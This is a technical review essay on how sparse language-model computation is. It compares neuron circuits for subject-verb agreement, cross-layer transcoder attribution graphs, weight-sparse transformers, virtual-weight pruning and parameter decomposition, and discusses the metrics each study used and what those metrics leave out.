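A trace with 1% of the edges still misses much of a model's output distribution, and a reduced model that only has to pass a lenient accuracy test still runs thousands of neurons in every layer. Circuits for single tasks are far smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al., ICML 2026) reports that about 200 MLP neurons are enough for Llama 3.1 8B to choose between a singular and a plural verb. These results are compatible because a reduced model has to preserve much less of the original model's behavior to pass a test on one task.

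### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

Arora and colleagues used four kinds of unfinished sentence. In the simplest, the model reads "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". The others contain a second noun that can mislead it, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence has a partner in which the subject's number is different. For each task, the researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs and tested the ranking on 40 others. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, fixed the rest at their average values, and measured the margin between the scores (logits) of the two verb forms:

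$$m = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}} .$$

They then compared the average margin with that of the full model $M$ and that of a model with every neuron ablated, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\overline{m}(C) - \overline{m}(\varnothing)}{\overline{m}(M) - \overline{m}(\varnothing)} .$$

Completeness is the same ratio as faithfulness, but measured with the circuit ablated and all the other neurons kept. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

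They ranked the neurons with RelP, a variant of attribution patching. Both methods multiply a gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations on the two inputs, but RelP computes the gradient as if each nonlinear function multiplied its input by a fixed number during that run. The function SiLU, for example, is $x \cdot s(x)$, where $s$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At $x = -3$, $s$ is 0.047 and the output is −0.14. The true gradient there is −0.088, and multiplying it by −3 gives +0.26, which has the wrong sign. RelP fixes the multiplier at 0.047 and gets −0.14, which matches the function's output.

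RelP also holds the attention weights and the normalisation factor constant. Gated MLP blocks need one more rule because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each, which adds up to 12. RelP halves the gradient so that the total is 6. It needs one backward pass, whereas the averaged gradients that Arora and colleagues used for comparison took ten.

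With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This small size depends largely on measuring neurons after the nonlinear function, before the block's last matrix. Many earlier studies instead used the coordinates of the block's output vector, and circuits built from those were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues found a similar gap in two Gemma 2 models. They suggest that neurons are more meaningful units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Each output coordinate, by contrast, mixes small contributions from all the block's neurons.

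Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million neurons by this count, and a circuit of 200 contains about one in 11,000 of them. In Szatkowski and colleagues' accuracy test on the same model, about 6,900 neurons per layer remained, or about 220,000 for each token.

Part of this gap arises because the experiment ablates only MLP neurons, leaving the attention heads and residual connections intact. The heads can still carry the plural number of "secretaries" to the end of the sentence. The 200 neurons are therefore those the rest of the network needs for this choice, and the whole circuit is larger. The ablated neurons also still output their average values. But the averages alone don't explain the result, since neurons still gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues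 used zeros instead.

The circuit is also much less sparse in its connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. (They call this 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 of 500,000 would be 20%.)

### What a difference between two scores leaves out

The margin between two verb forms is only a small part of a prediction. Suppose the full model gives "have" a probability of 0.40 and "has" 0.05, and the reduced model gives them 0.08 and 0.01. Both models have a ratio of 8 and therefore a margin of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, so the circuit gets a perfect score. But in the reduced model, 0.36 of the probability has moved to other tokens, and the most likely token may no longer be a verb.

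Anything that raises both scores equally doesn't change the margin. For example, a neuron that detects that a verb should come next might add 5 to the scores of both "have" and "has", which greatly affects the prediction but not the test result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the scores have 99,999 independent differences, which together determine every token's probability. A circuit for subject-verb agreement has to preserve only one of these differences, while a trace with a low total variation distance has to preserve all those that affect likely tokens.

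Averaging makes the test even easier to pass. If the full model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 4, both average 3, so faithfulness is 1 even though neither margin matches.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons without contrasting sentences, by comparing each activation with zero. Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than averaged gradients did. This evidence is useful because ordinary text doesn't come paired with contrasting sentences. But the researchers still scored the circuits by the margin between the two verb forms, so the experiment still relied on a contrasting word.

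A completeness near 0 means that the model's preference for the right verb form largely disappears without these neurons, even though more than two million others are running normally. Information about grammatical number therefore does pass through a small set of neurons, but the experiment doesn't show how many neurons the model needs to predict a verb at all.

### General-purpose components

Contrasting inputs also cancel general-purpose components. Ferrando and Voita measured how often each head in GPT-2 small had at least one edge in the graphs extracted for contrasting kinds of sentence, then subtracted one frequency from the other, which removed the general-purpose heads. A head that appeared in 98% of the graphs for both kinds would have a difference of zero, while a head that appeared in 90% of the graphs for one kind and 10% for the other would have a difference of 80 percentage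 points.

Some of these heads attend to the previous token, which is useful for almost any text. Ferrando and Voita found that such heads were generally important in Llama 2, as were heads that join the pieces of a word split into several tokens. The count for a single-task circuit can exclude both kinds, but the model still needs them to make the whole prediction.

Arora and colleagues had to remove such components by hand when they worked without a contrast. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and attributed the sum of the model's five highest scores to individual neurons. Twelve neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, so the researchers excluded them as uninformative about the task. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions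 and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the answer as expected for five of the six groups.

Excluding the twelve neurons makes sense when explaining how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, but it would be a mistake when estimating density, because neurons that matter for every prediction are part of the computation for each one.

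The choice of test can also make a ranking look bad. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where 0 is the best score, Arora and colleagues list 0.83 for Information Flow Routes on the Mary and John task with Llama 3.1, which is worse than random selection (0.74) and RelP (0.01). This is probably because Information Flow Routes ranks general-purpose edges first, and these do little for the margin between two names. Kervadec and colleagues' ranking is derived from this method, but they test it on the whole distribution, where general-purpose edges matter.

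### Superposition and learned features

Other researchers get small circuits by changing the unit. The reason for doing so is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

When only $f_2$ is present, both neurons are active, so the activations look dense even though the input has only one feature. A later layer can recover the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with each feature's direction. This gives 1 for $f_2$ and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

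The scheme breaks down if features often occur together. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ both present, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two signals is half as strong. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. If a network uses superposition, a description in terms of features should be sparser than one in terms of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder searches for such features by rewriting one set of activations. A transcoder goes further and imitates a computation, since it reads what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well. If $a^{k}$ contains the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $l$ is

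$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} a^{k} .$$

They trained these transcoders at Anthropic for two of the company's models.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

In either model, fewer than 1 in 100,000 dictionary features are active. Doubling the dictionary would halve this share if the number of active features stayed the same, so the absolute counts are more informative. They are low for an entire forward pass at one position, but they cover only the MLP blocks.

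They also come with considerable error. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the smaller model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because they used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, 88 features per token are not enough to reproduce the model's predictions in general.

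### How much an attribution graph explains

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each MLP output that the features fail to reproduce, as an "error node". They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The combined system then gives exactly the original output, and one feature's influence on another is its activation times a weight. The result is an attribution graph that connects features, input tokens and error nodes to the output.

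Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of features. The completeness score, which is unrelated to Arora and colleagues' measure of the same name, is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. In one example graph, made with the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

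This gap is about the size one would expect if errors compound. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 steps for another example graph. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each step, the share still explained after a path of that length would be roughly $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$.

Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, so the researchers prune them. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, they report the following.

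| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting gives the graph with 55 nodes. These scores measure influence within the graph, counting removed nodes as errors. The researchers don't rerun the model with only those 55 nodes, so a score of 0.70 isn't comparable to a faithfulness of 0.70 in an ablation experiment.

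Fixing the attention weights also excludes the computation that produced them. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that "Sally" in the prompt leads to "Sally" in the output, but not why a head attended to that word, which is the more interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can make the graphs nearly useless.

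Counting active features also misses features that matter because they are inactive. In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features promotes declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress that group. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph because they are inactive, although the answer depends on their being off.

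### Imposed and discovered sparsity

The main objection to learned features is that the researchers build the sparsity in. A transcoder's training loss has the form

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty on active features},$$

and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and more error. To that extent, 88 features per token is a setting that the researchers chose. In an extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every sentence in a collection could describe each sentence with a single active feature, whatever the network did with it. Gao and colleagues raise a milder version of this objection in their work on weight-sparse models, suggesting that circuits of learned features may partly reflect the chosen abstractions.

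Some evidence suggests that large dictionaries split things too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

They reply by testing the features in the original model, which has no sparsity penalty. When they suppressed one feature, the effects on other features had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. So the graphs contain real information about the model. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the original model and in its replacement pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

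Arora and colleagues' result also supports a partial reply. With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. Neurons are part of the model itself, and no one trained them to give a sparse description, so the sparsity of this task can't be merely a product of the autoencoder's penalty.

The two groups disagree about how neurons compare with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons whose weak activations they had set to zero, and the transcoders did better on every measure. Arora and colleagues object that a fair comparison would have applied the same gradient-based tracing to all the neurons. But their own comparison used ordinary sparse autoencoders and simple grammatical tasks, so it doesn't show whether neurons would match cross-layer transcoders on harder prompts.

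Active features can also be few while the computation that connects them is dense. Suppose three features are active before an MLP block and three after it. Each output feature could depend on one input feature or on all three, and the number of active features would be six either way. The Jacobian tells the two cases apart. It is a table of derivatives,

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\, (\text{output feature } i)}{\partial\, (\text{input feature } j)},$$

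with three nonzero entries in the first case and nine in the second.

According to Gao and colleagues, Farnik and colleagues (2025) train sparse autoencoders so that this table is sparse too. Jacobian sparse autoencoders therefore address computation directly, but they again depend on a penalty. Applying the method to a network with random weights could separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of training. If the Jacobian were just as sparse there, the sparsity would come from the penalty, whereas a sparser Jacobian in the trained network would be evidence that training had produced it.

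### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to change the model itself. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which each neuron has only a few connections, on Python code. They tested these models on 20 tasks that require choosing between two continuations, such as `]` and `]]` at the end of a list. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

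Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues set each removed node to its average over the whole training distribution, which contains less information about the task than an average over similar sentences would. But as with subject-verb agreement, the task is still only a choice between two continuations.

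Circuit size here means the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and this definition accounts for part of the difference. Suppose 30 neurons read from the same 30 coordinates of the residual stream. In a dense model, nearly all 900 weights between them are nonzero, so the circuit has about 900 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model has two nonzero incoming weights, the same number of neurons gives 60 edges. The 16-fold figure therefore doesn't measure how many neurons in a dense model are superfluous.

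The small circuits do describe the sparse models well enough to predict their mistakes. In one model, an attention head measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model began to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would mislead the model. Their diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the search had kept.

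Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, mention a replication by Drori in which the circuits in weight-sparse models were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to what the model computes. Gao and colleagues' best evidence that the circuits are faithful is that removing them severely damages performance, along with the successful predictions about long lists. They accept that their ablation test is imperfect.

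At a fixed total size, making a model sparser worsens its predictions, although a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can be more capable and easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

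Gao and colleagues' results show that a network can perform simple tasks with very few connections, but not that ordinary models do so. To connect their sparse models to an ordinary dense model, they trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

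### Connections in ordinary models

Two 2026 studies look for sparse connections in models with ordinary training, using general text instead of single tasks. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier neurons and attention outputs determine whether a given MLP neuron is active. Each earlier component $s$ adds a fixed vector $u_s$ to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation $c_s$ that varies with the input. If the later neuron reads the stream with weights $w$, the relevance of $s$ is the variance of its contribution:

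$$R_s = (w \cdot u_s)^2 \; \mathrm{Var}(c_s),$$

where $c_s$ already includes the effect of normalisation. A component scores low if the neuron hardly reads its direction or if its activation hardly varies.

A few terms can account for most of the variance in such a sum. Suppose a neuron receives input from 10,000 earlier components, and 100 of these inputs have a variance of 1 while the rest have a variance of 0.001. If the inputs vary independently, the top 1% account for 91% of the total variance (100 out of 109.9).

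In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, Knittel and Pfister kept each neuron's most relevant inputs and replaced the others with their averages. Small subsets of inputs preserved the neurons' activations well. When they did this in all layers at once, perplexity stayed close to the original at moderate levels of sparsity. This is stronger evidence than a test on one task, because perplexity is measured on ordinary text and errors in early layers could spread to later ones.

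A network can use all of its neurons even if each one has few inputs. If 10,000 neurons each take input from a different 1% of the 10,000 neurons in the previous layer, together they can depend on all 10,000. Also, replacing connections with their averages is usually a milder test than setting them to zero.

Turner and colleagues found much less sparsity in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every direct connection between its input tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. Each connected pair has its own "virtual weight", for a total of about 331 million. Of these, 16.8 million connect the 4,096 input tokens to the 4,096 output tokens, but they are computed from vectors containing only 2.1 million numbers. The model therefore can't set each weight independently, and some take values that serve no purpose, like the −0.5 in the example with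 three features.

Turner and colleagues call such weights interference weights. In one clear example they found, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections usually outweigh this one, so it does little harm to the model's predictions. A large weight therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses a connection.

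To find the weights that matter, they estimated how much each one changes the output probabilities and removed the least effective first.

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing 70% of the virtual weights lowers the average probability of the right token by only about 1%. But the remaining 99 million are 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. With 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the original parameters, the model does much worse.

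Nearly half the weights in a random sample reduced the loss on average, but their benefits were very uneven. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all weights would account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would account for 99%. They made these estimates by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

They conclude that the model is still dense with this choice of units (this basis), and suspect that better units would give a sparser description. For example, suppose that 1,000 tokens typical of English all suppress the same 1,000 tokens typical of French. Describing this token by token takes a million weights. With one unit for each language, it takes 1,000 weights to recognise English, 1,000 to link the French unit to the French tokens, and one to connect the two units.

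Their result also covers all contexts together, while a trace covers only one. A connection from "IN" does nothing when "IN" is absent, so the model may need far fewer virtual weights for any one token.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for such units in the weights themselves. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

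where component $c$ detects the direction $v_c$ in its input and responds by writing $u_c$. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains how to decide which components are active. A learned function gives each one an importance for each token, and the component is active if its importance is above zero. The importance reflects whether researchers can ablate the component without changing the output, so this count is closer to a test of use than a count of large activations is.

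*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It splits the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 have a noticeable role. On average, 205 are active at each token position, which is 2.1% of those 10,000 and 0.5% of all components. This is between eight and nine per matrix, though a matrix could in principle need as many as 768.

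Among the results on learned units, this one is the closest to a direct estimate of computation density. It covers attention as well as MLP matrices, and it applies to every position in ordinary text. However, the model is tiny, and sparsity is again part of the objective. Goodfire, the company that developed the method, says the aim is to find simple components, only a small fraction of which are needed for each input.

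The methods now depend less on researchers choosing the number of active components in advance. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version required researchers to set the expected number per input, and it found the right components in toy models only for a very narrow range of settings. Removing this requirement makes the number of active components closer to a measurement, though it still depends on how the method assigns importance. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". An importance function that processes each token separately has to give a component the same importance at both occurrences of "bank", even though the second is probably more relevant to "manager". The paper proposes a function that also uses the surrounding tokens.

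In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum, one commenter doubted that transformers are very sparse, but thought that small ones might still have sparse explanations because the reality they model probably does. A reply on LessWrong conceded that the paper's method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. Contrasting inputs cancel this kind of general-purpose computation, and Arora and colleagues excluded it by hand, so it is the part of a prediction that small circuits describe least well.
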